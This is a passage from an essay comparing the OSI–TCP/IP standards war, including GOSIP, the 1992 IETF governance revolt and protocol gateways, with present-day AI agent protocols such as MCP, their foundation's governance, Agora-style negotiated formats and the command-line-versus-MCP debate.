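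In the model of the two suites, the mandate reduced the extra cost of owning OSI but did not increase n_O, the number of people an OSI user could reach, because unused software adds nothing to n_O. Unused software also generates no complaints, so a supplier could win government contracts with a poor product and have little reason to improve it.

OSI was also incomplete. Cerf and Mills listed routing, network management and directories among the standards that ISO had not finished. Without these standards, routers from different makers had no common OSI method for exchanging information about which paths were open, and users had no common way to look up each other's addresses.

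A stricter rule on waivers might have been worse, because it would have made agencies give up working networks for products that could not yet replace them. The exceptions existed largely because OSI was not ready, and an agency that needed something outside GOSIP did not have to ask for one.

Nearly two years after the rule took effect, NIST's advice had become more cautious. Its CSL Bulletin *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) told agencies that complete open systems were not yet available and that they would have to choose a strategy.

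### The government changes its mind

At the request of the White House budget office, NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to reconsider the policy. The panel released a draft in January 1994 and received 81 comments. NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* summarised them for Internet engineers. American organisations favoured the draft by two to one, while foreign ones opposed it by three to one. Most standards organisations were strongly against it. Only a few federal agencies commented, although the policy was meant for them.

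The slides call the supporters "real users and real vendors" and the opponents "special interests". NASA ran a TCP/IP network, so this was hardly neutral. Still, the split is what you would expect if the standards organisations had more to lose from the change than the people running networks did.

The final report followed in May. According to NIST, the panel concluded that no single protocol suite could meet all the government's needs. It advised agencies to consider technical merit and the market as well as whether a protocol was an official standard.

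The Commerce Department approved the new policy in May 1995. The replacement's name, given in the Federal Register's *Announcing the Standard for Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)* (1995), no longer mentioned OSI. Agencies could now choose TCP/IP without also buying OSI, and those that still wanted OSI could use a separate specification.

NIST withdrew even this standard in 1998. By then, Congress had directed agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where they could. A NIST list from the period, *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*, explains that the government no longer needed to mandate standards that duplicated the industry's own.

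### When a mandate works

ARPA's 1983 order to switch to TCP had two advantages that GOSIP lacked. ARPA knew that the software worked, because some of its contractors had run TCP alongside the old protocol for several years. By the last six months before the deadline, about 30 computers were using it, according to the National Research Council. ARPA could also disconnect anyone who ignored the order.

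A mandate is most likely to succeed when it requires people to use a protocol, working products already exist, and its issuer controls something users need. It also helps if the mandate covers most of the intended users. The table applies these conditions to four policies from the period.

| Policy | Required use? | Controlled the connection? | Working products? | Covered most contacts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
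| ARPANET's change to TCP/IP, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSFNET's TCP/IP rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many American researchers |
| JANET's plan to adopt OSI | Yes, eventually | Yes | Few | No |
| GOSIP | No, only purchase | No | Few | No |

JANET is the most useful case because its managers controlled the connection but didn't have a complete OSI service, or authority over many of the people their users wanted to reach.

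It matters less whether a mandate covers most of the systems an organization communicates with if those systems already support the standard. For example, in 2015 the US government could order its websites to use encrypted connections because visitors' browsers already supported them.

Four cases are too few to prove a general rule, and both successes involved TCP/IP. But the conditions explain why JANET's managers failed even though they had more power over their users than NIST had over federal agencies.

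### Official work on AI agents

Several official bodies are now working on standards for agents. Such a body can write a rival protocol, write a profile of an existing one, or set requirements that several protocols could meet.

| Body | Work relevant to agents | Type of work | Must anyone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026 to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' identity and security | Support for other people's protocols | No |
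| ITU-T, the CCITT's successor | Recommendation F.748.46, on requirements and evaluation methods for agents based on large AI models | Requirements | Only if a country puts it into law |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI | Standards on terminology, risk and how organisations manage AI | Requirements | No, but customers can insist on them |
| Chinese standards bodies | Standards for AI, including work on how agents connect | Requirements, and possibly a rival protocol | Yes for standards marked GB, no for those marked GB/T |
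| European Union | The AI Act, which requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and technical standards to support it | Requirements | Yes for the Act, no for the standards |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | A community group on protocols that let agents find and identify each other | Possible rival to parts of A2A | No |
| IETF | Discussion of use cases and requirements | Requirements so far | No |

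None of this work closely resembles GOSIP, which specified exactly which protocols buyers were to order. NIST has the closest institutional link because it also issued GOSIP, but it now promotes protocols that companies and open-source projects write. It still has no regulatory power.

The European Union has much more power because it can keep a product off its market. But the AI Act tells suppliers what a high-risk system must do and leaves the choice of protocol to them. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, but it may show compliance in other ways.

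The W3C group and the Chinese work are the most likely sources of rival protocols. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and its reports are not W3C standards, so the group would have to win users the way any open-source project does. A Chinese protocol could spread faster if the government made it compulsory or large state buyers required it.

### The IETF's slow start

The IETF matters most to the comparison with OSI, because its methods helped TCP/IP win. Its work on agents began with an informal meeting at its November 2025 conference in Montreal. About 125 people attended in person and roughly as many online, according to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post by one of the two organisers. The organisers had drafted a sample charter for a working group, the kind of team that writes Internet standards, and planned to develop a formal proposal over the following months.

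In July 2026 the engineers Jonathan Rosenberg of Five9 and Cullen Jennings of Cisco published a longer document, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, which divides agent communication into three kinds. They see no apparent need for new standards between people and agents, because existing chat, voice and video systems handle that communication. That leaves communication between agents and tools, and between agents, particularly when they belong to different organisations.

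One of their examples is a travel company's agent that needs to book a seat with an airline. The travel company may book through its own account with the airline, in which case the airline may know only which company is asking. Or the traveller may have the account and give the agent permission to use it, in which case the airline can check what that traveller has allowed. A protocol that only required agents to identify themselves would not specify whose identity they should give.

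Anyone can submit such a document, and this one had no official standing in the IETF. Eight months after the Montreal meeting, Rosenberg and Jennings still described their aim as preparing for "possible standards activity". Three weeks later, MCP's developers released the July revision of their protocol, which thousands of servers already used.

### Are these bodies repeating OSI?

The case for saying so is that many committees cover overlapping subjects and are moving much more slowly than the companies. The IETF post argues that a standards organisation's work usually spreads further than one company's. OSI's supporters made much the same argument, and Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP without such an organisation's help.

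But most of the bodies are working differently from ISO, which designed a complete suite before there were products and asked the world to move to it. The IETF organisers have said they will work with the people who created today's protocols, and their draft examines MCP, A2A and AGNTCY. The ITU, SC 42 and the European Union are mainly writing requirements. A company could meet these without replacing MCP, so nobody has to give up the protocols they already use.

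Government mandates for agents could repeat GOSIP's mistake, which was to make agencies buy products that supported OSI without ensuring that they used it. Suppose a government requires every agent it buys to support human approval of risky actions. A supplier adds the feature and an official confirms that it exists, but the office that uses the agent switches it off because the requests are annoying. Requiring MCP would not prevent this, because MCP leaves most decisions about approval to the host application.

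A government could mandate a standard more effectively by enforcing it through a service that it runs and that people want their agents to use. This can give it the same kind of control that ARPA had. A tax office, for instance, could refuse to release a person's records to any agent that lacked that person's authorisation. It would first need to publish working software and test it with a few suppliers. It would then not have to inspect anyone's purchases, because an agent that did not comply would not get the records.

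## Who controls the specification, from the 1992 IETF revolt to the Agentic AI Foundation

Countries voted on OSI, while Cerf and Kahn directed TCP/IP from ARPA without a vote. The historian Andrew Russell treats this control as a strength in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). In IEEE Spectrum, he explains that American government money shielded TCP/IP's designers from international politics. Andrew Sullivan, summarising Russell's case in the mailing-list discussion *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, wrote that the designers had only one customer to satisfy, while OSI's committees had many with competing interests. If Russell is right, TCP/IP was less open than OSI, at least during its development.

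Dave Crocker, who ran commercial TCP/IP projects in the late 1980s, replied in the same discussion that central funding did not mean central decision-making. He wrote that ARPA sometimes stepped in at important moments, but that most decisions needed agreement among very independent people. Participation was fairly open at first and completely open from about 1987. The RFCs spread even more widely than participation did, and in 1997 Crocker came across someone in northern Borneo who had read them.

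Both accounts fit the facts, because they describe different decisions. Engineers argued freely over details, but ARPA turned down INWG's compromise in 1976 and forced the ARPANET to switch protocols in 1983. By 1987 TCP and IP had been military standards for seven years. Newcomers could read and improve the design, but they had come too late to choose it. They also had no say in who sat on the IAB, which still approved every Internet standard.

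### The Internet runs short of addresses

By 1992 the Internet had about a million hosts and was outgrowing its addressing scheme. IP addresses had 32 bits, which allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, but administrators assigned them in blocks of a few fixed sizes. A Class B block covered about 65,000 computers and a Class C block only 253. A university with 1,000 computers could take one Class B block and waste most of it, or four Class C blocks.

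Gross and Almquist (1992), in *IESG Deliberations on Routing and Addressing*, estimated that the unassigned Class B blocks would run out in less than two years. Using the smaller Class C blocks instead meant routers had to store more routes. They kept a route to every network, so a university with four Class C blocks took up four entries instead of the one needed for a Class B block. Most high-end routers then in use could hold about 16,000 routes, enough for another 12 to 18 months of growth. Routers on the American military's network already could not hold all the routes.

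Phill Gross chaired the IETF and its steering group, the IESG, which supervised the working groups. He also co-chaired ROAD, a group on routing and addressing that met between November 1991 and March 1992. It recommended Classless Inter-Domain Routing (CIDR), which lets routers treat a run of neighbouring blocks as a single route. The university's four blocks would then need only one entry.

CIDR would postpone the shortage of addresses but not prevent it. In the long term, the Internet needed a new version of IP with longer addresses, but ROAD could not agree on one. Gross and Almquist thought the biggest problem was having too many possible solutions. The IESG wanted six more months to compare them.

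### The IAB chooses CLNP

The IAB met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992 and decided that six months was too long to wait. On 1 July its chairman, Lyman Chapin (1992), announced in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group* that the IETF should adopt CIDR and plan a new "IP version 7" based on CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol, which had longer addresses. TCP and the existing applications would stay.

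The choice was less surprising than it later seemed. CLNP was already a finished standard. According to the IETF's *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*, the IAB and the IESG had also agreed in January 1991 to assume that TCP/IP and OSI would coexist for a long time. Under that assumption, it made sense for the two to share a network layer.

Chapin insisted that the plan did not mean adopting OSI. He admitted that it went against the Internet tradition of letting engineers try rival proposals until the best one emerged, but he feared the Internet would "drown in its own explosive success" before they finished.

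The protests began the next day. Craig Partridge (1992), in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, began by objecting to the loss of control. If the Internet used ISO's protocol, CLNP, its engineers would need ISO's approval for every change to the network layer. They could publish their own version instead, but manufacturers would then have to support both versions.

Partridge also objected that CLNP would undo work engineers had already finished. IP could already send one stream of data to many receivers at once, a feature called multicast, and manufacturers were selling products that used it. CLNP had only proposals for multicast, and Partridge thought it was about five years behind IP. Experimental software for mobile computers would also have to be redesigned. He asked the IAB to let engineers develop at least one alternative in parallel.

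The announcement caused much less trouble in Europe. Daniel Karrenberg forwarded it to RIPE, a forum for European network operators, and recommended that they endorse it. By the time he asked again, he had received only one reply, which was in favour.

### "Rough consensus and running code"

The IAB withdrew its proposal at the IETF's next meeting, which drew nearly 700 people to Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 13 to 17 July. On the fourth day David Clark, an MIT computer scientist and former IAB chair, gave a talk about the Internet's future, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992). He compared the IAB's role in approving standards to that of the House of Lords. He also considered a body like the US Supreme Court, but firmly rejected life appointments. One slide ended with "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code," which became the IETF's motto.

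Clark was much less certain in the rest of the talk. On the same slide he listed the attractions of an open process, which lets everyone be heard, and of a closed one, which makes progress. He thought the Internet's engineers were good at building things that worked, but bad at setting a long-term direction and at adapting their procedures to their growing numbers. The IAB had tried to set a long-term direction and failed, so the IETF still needed a way to set one.

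### Was it a revolt against OSI?

IEEE Spectrum calls these events a "palace revolt", in which engineers biased against OSI rejected a useful idea and sacked their leaders for heresy. Dave Crocker, who was on the IESG in 1992, called this a gross mischaracterisation in a mailing-list reply. He thought CLNP had a reasonable chance of being selected on its merits. In his view, people resented that the IAB chose it before they had finished comparing the candidates. They were already frustrated with how the IAB used its authority, and Kobe brought the quarrel to a crisis.

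Crocker's opinion of CLNP's chances deserves some weight because he was working on a rival proposal at the time. John Day disagreed in the same discussion of IEEE Spectrum's article, saying that the ground rules for the new protocol had ruled out CLNP. Crocker replied that they had not done so before Kobe, but left open whether they did afterwards. Both may be right, in which case the IAB spoiled the chances of the protocol it favoured.

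Partridge's message also suggests that the usual account is too simple. He objected to CLNP's origin in ISO because he was concerned about who would approve future changes, and he gave technical reasons as well. An engineer with no prejudice against OSI could have made the same argument.

Steve Crocker, Dave's brother, gives a kinder view of the IAB in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* (1994). He reported that many, perhaps all, of its members thought they were giving advice and opening up the discussion. He partly blamed the Internet's growth, which had put two or three layers of management between the IAB and the working groups.

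This is hard to reconcile with the announcement. Chapin invited a lively discussion, but most readers would have taken the announcement as a decision, because he also wrote that engineering work had to begin immediately and that the IAB had deliberately recommended none of the alternatives.

### Choosing leaders by lot

*'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) credits the Internet's pioneers with "bureaucratic innovations" that historians often overlook. Some of the most unusual came out of this dispute. In August 1992 Cerf, by then president of the Internet Society, asked the IETF to review how it chose leaders and settled disagreements. The Society was a new non-profit that had just become the IAB's parent body. Steve Crocker chaired the review, which produced an estimated 20 megabytes of email.

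He and Carl Malamud proposed replacing the IAB and the IESG with two new boards. At the IETF's November meeting, Chapin and other IAB members prevented this by agreeing that the IESG should make the final decision on every standard. The change took effect within weeks. The IAB gave up its main power while its members were still in office, so "sacked" is too strong a word.

The engineers still had to decide how to choose future leaders. An election would have required a list of eligible voters, and the IETF had no formal members. They settled on a nominating committee of seven volunteers, drawn by lot if more than seven came forward. Volunteers only had to have attended two IETF meetings. The committee would fill places on the IAB and the IESG for two-year terms, with half the places coming up each year. The first leaders chosen this way were due to take office in March 1993.

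A lottery is an odd way for a standards body to fill a committee, but it kept companies from guaranteeing themselves a place by sending more employees to meetings. Sending more people only improves a company's chances.

The IETF still works this way, with somewhat different numbers. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe the current rules.

| Rule | Agreed in November 1992 | Now |
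|---|---|---|
| Nominating committee | 7 volunteers, by lot if necessary | 10 volunteers, by lot |
| Who can volunteer | Anyone who has attended two meetings | For example, anyone who has attended three of the last five |
| Starting a recall | A complaint that an ombudsman cannot resolve | A petition from 20 eligible participants |
| Removing a leader | Two thirds of a randomly drawn committee | Three quarters of a randomly drawn committee |

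### Who controls MCP and the AAIF

Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP. They hold the position for life unless they choose to leave, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Below them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions. Anyone can contribute code or ideas, and active contributors can rise to the lower ranks, but the leaders choose who joins them. Open-source programmers call this kind of leader a "benevolent dictator for life". The arrangement is common in projects that one or two people started.

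When Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF in December 2025, this arrangement stayed in place. The AAIF manages a budget, promotes its projects and decides which new ones to accept. Members pay for one of four ranks, and the charter limits the top rank, platinum, to eight members. The same eight have held it since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

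Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board. The gold members share one seat, while silver and associate members have none. Only platinum members have seats on the technical committee, which oversees the foundation's technical vision.

For the first three years, the charter also lets each platinum member that has contributed a project veto changes to the charter, new rules, additional projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues list Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If the three years run from the launch, the veto will expire in December 2028.

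One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the governing board. Every lead and core maintainer of MCP works for one of the eight platinum companies.

### How an outsider could change the rules

Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants MCP to record which staff member authorised each of an agent's actions. She can write a proposal and argue for it in public. If the core maintainers reject it, she can appeal to the lead maintainers, but she cannot replace either group.

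Her hospital could pay to join the AAIF, but that would not help much. Silver members have no seat on the board, and all the gold members share one. The hospital could not become a platinum member because all eight places are taken, and any one of three companies could veto a ninth. Even a seat on the board would not let it overrule MCP's maintainers on a technical question.

At the IETF, she could join a working group without paying for membership. The chair would have to make sure the group addressed her objections, although the group could still go ahead without her agreement. If she thought the leaders were blocking good work, she could attend enough meetings to volunteer for the nominating committee, or find 19 other eligible people and petition to recall one of them. This would take a lot of time and she might well lose, but MCP does not offer her this route.

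### Two closer comparisons

Because the IETF is a demanding benchmark for a foundation only a year old, Bucknall and colleagues also compare the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which runs software across large groups of computers. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models.

| | IETF | AAIF and MCP | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
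|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | No paid ranks | At most 8, with one board seat each | No maximum, one board seat each | No maximum, one board seat each |
| Gold members | No paid ranks | One board seat between them | One board seat per 5 members, up to 3 | One board seat per 3 members |
| Silver members | No paid ranks | No board seats | One board seat per 10 members, up to 3 | One board seat per 10 members, up to 3 |
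| Other places in the leadership | A randomly drawn committee fills most senior posts | None | The chairs of two technical bodies and two elected developers | One associate member and one person from the technical council |
| Who sits on the main technical body | People chosen by the same random committee | Platinum members' appointees | 11 people chosen by the board, users, project maintainers and existing members | Appointees of platinum members, gold members and projects |
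| How a project can replace its leaders | A recall, or the end of a two-year term | No route for the community | Kubernetes contributors elect a steering committee, whose members serve two-year terms | A large majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer |

Companies can buy influence in all three Linux Foundation funds, but the AAIF leaves unusually little to anyone outside the top rank. Bucknall and colleagues found neither its limit on platinum members nor its three-year veto in the other two. The CNCF's charter also lists neutrality as a value and reserves one advisory body for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. The AAIF has no such body on which the hospital could seek a place.

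PyTorch is probably the most useful comparison for MCP. Like MCP, it has a lead maintainer with no fixed term, but its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could copy this rule without adopting elections or lotteries.

### The argument about legitimacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that people outside the MCP project have an interest in how it is run, because its own stewards describe it as becoming critical infrastructure. They do not accuse anyone of abusing these powers. However, a lead maintainer could favour an employer's models, hold back a feature that would help a competitor, or refuse a security measure that the employer disliked. Outsiders could complain but could not remove the person responsible. The leaders' authority would rest mainly on how quickly MCP had spread.

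The paper borrows three tests of legitimacy from political science: whether the people affected have a say, whether the process is transparent and accountable, and whether the results serve people well. MCP does fairly well on transparency because its developers work in public. It does worse on accountability, and the AAIF's small board gives most members little or no say. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge the results, but they accept that a small group might make MCP more secure by imposing features from the top, which would improve the results without giving the people affected a say.

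Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that a fast-growing protocol needs a few people with a consistent plan. OSI's committees are good evidence for this, because they settled disputes by adding options. Dave Crocker's experience of the IETF also suggests that open bodies can become slow. He complained in 2026 that most Internet work now takes years rather than months, although he did not blame the 1992 reforms.

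But a project can keep its leadership small and still let someone remove it, as PyTorch does. If MCP's concentrated power were meant to be temporary, we would also expect the rules to set an end date. Bucknall and colleagues found no end date apart from the AAIF's three-year period, and only the two lead maintainers can propose one for MCP.

Another defence is that anyone unhappy with MCP can fork it, meaning they can copy the code and develop it separately. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, because the companies most able to support one already support MCP.

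This seems right for the hospital but too pessimistic for a company such as Google. A fork that only added features could still communicate with existing MCP servers, so it would not start with no users. If Google put it in its own products, many developers would have a reason to support it. The threat of a fork may therefore protect large companies from one another but do little for everyone else. Even a large company would face the problem Partridge saw with a modified CLNP, that suppliers dislike supporting two versions of the same thing.

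The IETF is also less democratic in practice than in its rules. A few thousand specialists make decisions that affect billions of people. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of IETF drafts from 2010 to 2019. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, although these employees officially participate as individuals. Some critics say the confrontational style of debate drives away non-profit groups.

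These are good reasons not to treat the IETF as a model democracy, but they do little to excuse MCP. Engineers gain influence by writing many drafts, but an IETF leader who has written many can still lose office. A hospital or a small firm would have little influence over either body, but it could at least help replace the IETF's leaders.

### What 1992 suggests about MCP

The IETF's leaders became accountable 18 years after Cerf and Kahn published their design, when TCP/IP was already well ahead of OSI. The reforms came only after the IAB made a decision that threatened what engineers had built. If MCP follows the same course, its leaders will keep their current powers until MCP is hard to replace, then lose some of those powers after a decision that many users cannot accept.

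The July 2026 revision of MCP might have provoked a revolt, because it broke with the way existing servers worked. But their operators could ignore the change and keep using the old version, so they had no need to remove anyone over it. A revolt would be more likely if there were a deadline for dropping old versions, or a change that plainly favoured one company's models.

A revolt against MCP's leaders would also be harder to win. The IAB could not make anyone install a specification it published. It needed the cooperation of the engineers who objected, because they wrote much of the software and ran many of the networks. Those engineers also met in person three times a year. MCP's server owners are scattered, and many depend on assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to reach their users. If those companies agreed to stop accepting an old version of the protocol, most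 owners would have to upgrade or lose their users.

A successful revolt would therefore probably need the support of one of the large companies, which might want more control for itself rather than a lottery. This is a guess, based only on the 1992 case, about where the pressure would come from if it came.

More accountable leaders would not necessarily make MCP safer. The engineers who revolted in 1992 were defending software that already worked. Server owners with the same power could block a safety feature that would break their software.

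## Whether translation between protocols removes the need for a winner

The model of the two suites assumes that TCP/IP users and OSI users cannot reach each other at all. In practice, engineers could build a gateway to translate between the suites, carry one protocol inside another (tunnelling), or run both suites side by side. If one of these had worked well enough, it would hardly have mattered which suite won. The same applies to today's agent protocols.

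### Mail gateways

X.400, OSI's electronic mail, had to coexist with Internet mail, which used the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Kille (1986), in *Mapping between X.400 and RFC 822*, set out rules for a gateway that would convert messages between the two formats. He warned that writing a gateway required understanding more than the objects it converted. For example, an Internet message can name both its author and the person who sent it, such as a secretary. X.400's field for "authorising users" meant nearly, but not exactly, the same as the Internet's author field, so whoever wrote the gateway had to know how people used both.

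By 1992 the rules for translating between X.400 and RFC 822 mail filled more than 110 pages. In *Mapping between X.400(1988) / ISO 10021 and RFC 822*, Hardcastle-Kille (1992), the same engineer under a later surname, wrote that losing information in translation is "always a bad idea", but he also listed what an X.400 sender would lose.

| What the X.400 sender asked for | What an Internet recipient or the sender got |
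|---|---|
| A subject line | The recipient saw it |
| A mark of importance | The gateway added a new header, which the recipient's program might ignore |
| Notice of delivery | The gateway sent the notice itself, so it did not prove that the recipient had the message |
| Notice that the recipient had received it | Nothing |
| Confidentiality, protection against tampering, or proof of delivery | Nothing |

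If an X.400 sender had marked a service as critical and Internet mail did not support it, the gateway reported that it could not deliver the message. Otherwise it ignored the request for that service. Mail going from the Internet to X.400 lost much less, because X.400 could carry all of Internet mail's features at least partly. A message that crossed back and forth, as often happened with mailing lists, ended up with roughly the services of Internet mail.

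Early gateways also differed in how they converted messages. Houttuin recalled in a 1993 tutorial for gateway operators that this caused major problems when a message passed through more than one. So the conversion itself needed a standard. Paul Bryant of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory wrote in 1991 that gateways were well known as "a cause of loss of quality and frustration".

### Tunnels and dual running

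JANET's engineers tunnelled IP over X.25 by putting IP datagrams inside X.25 packets. ARPA had already run TCP/IP over X.25, and the historian Janet Abbate argues that this changed what X.25 was for. Its designers had meant it to be a complete network service, but once TCP handled end-to-end delivery, X.25 became just "a data conduit". Abbate adds that the OSI model made this easier to accept because it put TCP, IP and X.25 on different layers, where they looked like parts of one system instead of rivals.

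*ISO Transport Service on top of the TCP* (Rose and Cass, 1987) describes a way to run OSI applications over TCP. Work on these applications was slow because OSI's lower layers were unfinished, while TCP/IP was mature. Because OSI was layered, Rose and Cass could run TP0, its simplest transport protocol, over TCP and keep the interface the applications expected. They added a header to each block of data to mark where the block ended in TCP's continuous stream. TCP recovered any lost data, so the combination was as capable as TP4, OSI's transport protocol for unreliable networks.

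One method was intended to help Internet users move to OSI gradually. But it also gave them less reason to move, since they could now try OSI's applications without giving up TCP/IP.

The protocol underneath can do well, as TCP/IP did when it carried OSI applications. X.25 fared worse underneath IP, probably because it was easier to replace. IP could also run over Ethernet or a leased line, so JANET could later remove X.25 without disturbing its users. OSI applications could in principle have moved from TCP to OSI's own transport protocols, but few networks offered them.

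A tunnel does not let two people exchange messages if their applications use different protocols. An X.400 user whose mail travelled over TCP still needed a gateway to write to someone who used SMTP.

The third approach, running both suites, avoids translation. NSFNET's backbone did this with CLNP and IP, and by April 1991 its engineers had demonstrated CLNP in production. No information was lost to translation, but routers had to keep routes for both protocols, and a computer using both needed two sets of software.

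Running both suites can also help the larger one win. If every OSI site also runs TCP/IP, a newcomer can reach all of them with TCP/IP alone and has no reason to install OSI. GOSIP had this weakness.

### Adding a gateway to the model

Suppose that a gateway lets people reach users of the other suite, but that each of these users is worth only a fraction q as much as a user of their own suite. With q = 0 there is no gateway, and with q = 1 the gateway is perfect. A newcomer now chooses TCP/IP if

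v_T + b(n_T + q·n_O) > v_O + b(n_O + q·n_T)

which gives the lead that TCP/IP needs:

n_T − n_O > (v_O − v_T) / (b(1 − q))

With the same invented numbers as before (v_O = 10, v_T = 7 and b = 0.01), this lead is 300 / (1 − q).

| Quality of the gateway, q | Lead TCP/IP needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 30,000 |
| 1 | No lead is enough |

Without a gateway, the next person chose TCP/IP when it had 1,000 users and OSI had 600. With a gateway at q = 0.9, TCP/IP is worth 7 + 0.01 × (1,000 + 540) = 22.4 to that person and OSI is worth 10 + 0.01 × (600 + 900) = 25, so they choose OSI, the better suite, even though it has fewer users.

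A good gateway also makes fragmentation less harmful. Without one, each TCP/IP user loses 6 in value because they can't reach 600 people. With q = 0.9, the loss is only 0.6. But a good gateway may also make fragmentation last longer. The model assumes everyone agrees which suite is better. If banks prefer one and physicists the other, a good gateway lets both groups keep their choice, and the market may never settle on a winner.

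Users of the smaller suite gain more from the gateway. In this example, each OSI user gains 9 and each TCP/IP user 5.4. A company that controls the leading protocol may therefore prefer a poor gateway or none. Marro and Torr (2025) review the economic research in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* and note that firms with strong network effects can keep their users by making it hard to exchange data with rivals.

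A single value of q is too simple. With the mail gateways, q was fairly high for plain text but zero for proof of delivery. It was also zero for the X Window System, since a mail gateway could not carry a program's display. X.400's extra services worked only between X.400 users, so someone whose correspondents were mostly on the Internet got little benefit from them. The gateways connected OSI to more people but also hid some of its advantages, so they probably helped OSI less than the formula suggests.

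### Can AI push q towards one?

A mail gateway took years of expert work and covered one application. An AI model can read the documentation for two services, match up their data and write a program to convert it, perhaps in minutes. Marro and Torr argue that connecting services now takes so little work that any two could exchange data, which they call "universal interoperability". If a service has no interface for programs, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best score rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, while people score 78.24 per cent.

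If they are right, q approaches one and a protocol's lead stops mattering much. A developer could pick the best protocol and let AI connect it to the rest.

Marro and Torr also describe what could go wrong. A model may match two fields incorrectly or leave one out, and nobody may notice until the data is corrupt. A change to a website can break an adapter. Many companies forbid automated access in their terms of service, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, leads suspected AI crawlers into a maze of decoy pages. So q depends partly on whether the other side wants to be reached. Users could also become locked into whichever company's agent does the translating. Marro and Torr recommend adapters between MCP and A2A as a safeguard, but still want people to join the groups that write common standards.

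### Protocols that agents negotiate for themselves

Agents can also agree on a protocol as they go. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called Agora. In one example, a London tour company's agent needs weather forecasts from another agent.

1. The tour agent asks for the forecast in ordinary English, and the weather agent replies in English. Both have to run a language model for every exchange.
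2. After several requests, the tour agent proposes a fixed format. They agree that it will send a place and a date, and get back the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the conditions.
3. They write this down in a protocol document. Its identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the text, so any change to the text produces a different code.
4. Each agent writes a small program to handle its side. From then on, the tour agent sends the hash with its request, and neither side needs a language model to exchange the data.
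5. If a program fails, the agents return to English.

Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, compared with an average of $0.020 for one exchange in English, so the format paid for itself by the third use. In a larger trial, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and food delivery. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone.

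The agents in the trial were all cooperative, and the researchers had told them where to find each other. Outside the trial, a company would have to decide whether to run a program that its agent had written after talking to an unknown agent. The trial also shows that even agents that can talk freely benefit from fixed formats. As the agents shared their documents, they began to settle on common protocols for particular tasks. These documents could have network effects too, because a new agent saves money by using one that others already support.

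Vint Cerf expects something similar on a larger scale. In June 2026, he said natural language alone would not be enough for machines to coordinate because its ambiguity could make collaboration unreliable, and he predicted that formal protocols would emerge, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026). Agora's designers largely agree about the ambiguity. They give the example of an agent that asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit when the other agent's tool gives it in Celsius. They differ from Cerf mainly in expecting agents to write many of the formal protocols themselves.

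### Do agents need MCP at all?

Programmers have had a more practical version of this argument. A coding agent can type commands at the command line, as a programmer does, and many services already offer a command-line program. Zechner (2025) complained that many MCP servers merely duplicated such programs and filled the model's input with unnecessary text. In February 2026 Eric Holmes went further, arguing that MCP had "no real-world benefit" because models had already learned command-line tools from millions of manual pages and scripts (post quoted in Conffab, *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI*, 2026).

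Defenders replied that this works best for tools that models already know. chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) points out that a company's private command-line program also has to be explained to the model, and the explanation takes up space in the model's input just as MCP does. The article also distinguishes a server on the user's machine, which a command might replace, from a remote one shared across an organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation reported one speaker's view that the most capable systems would combine command-line programs and MCP.

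Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested the two approaches on one job. They asked agents to find an issue in a GitHub project, create a branch, patch a file, commit the change, open a request to merge it and count some files. They used seven agent programs and five models, and checked the project afterwards instead of trusting the agents' reports. The two programs that did not support MCP completed every run.

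These two also cost 5 to 28 times less than the other five, but MCP did not cause the gap, which appeared even when all seven used only the command line. When the researchers compared the two methods inside the same program, MCP cost from 0.43 to 29 times as much as the command line. Failures were equally common with both, though failed runs wasted 12.9 per cent of the money spent on MCP and 2.2 per cent of that spent on the command line. The test shows that agents can do without MCP when a service has a good command-line program that models know well, but it does not show which is cheaper in general.

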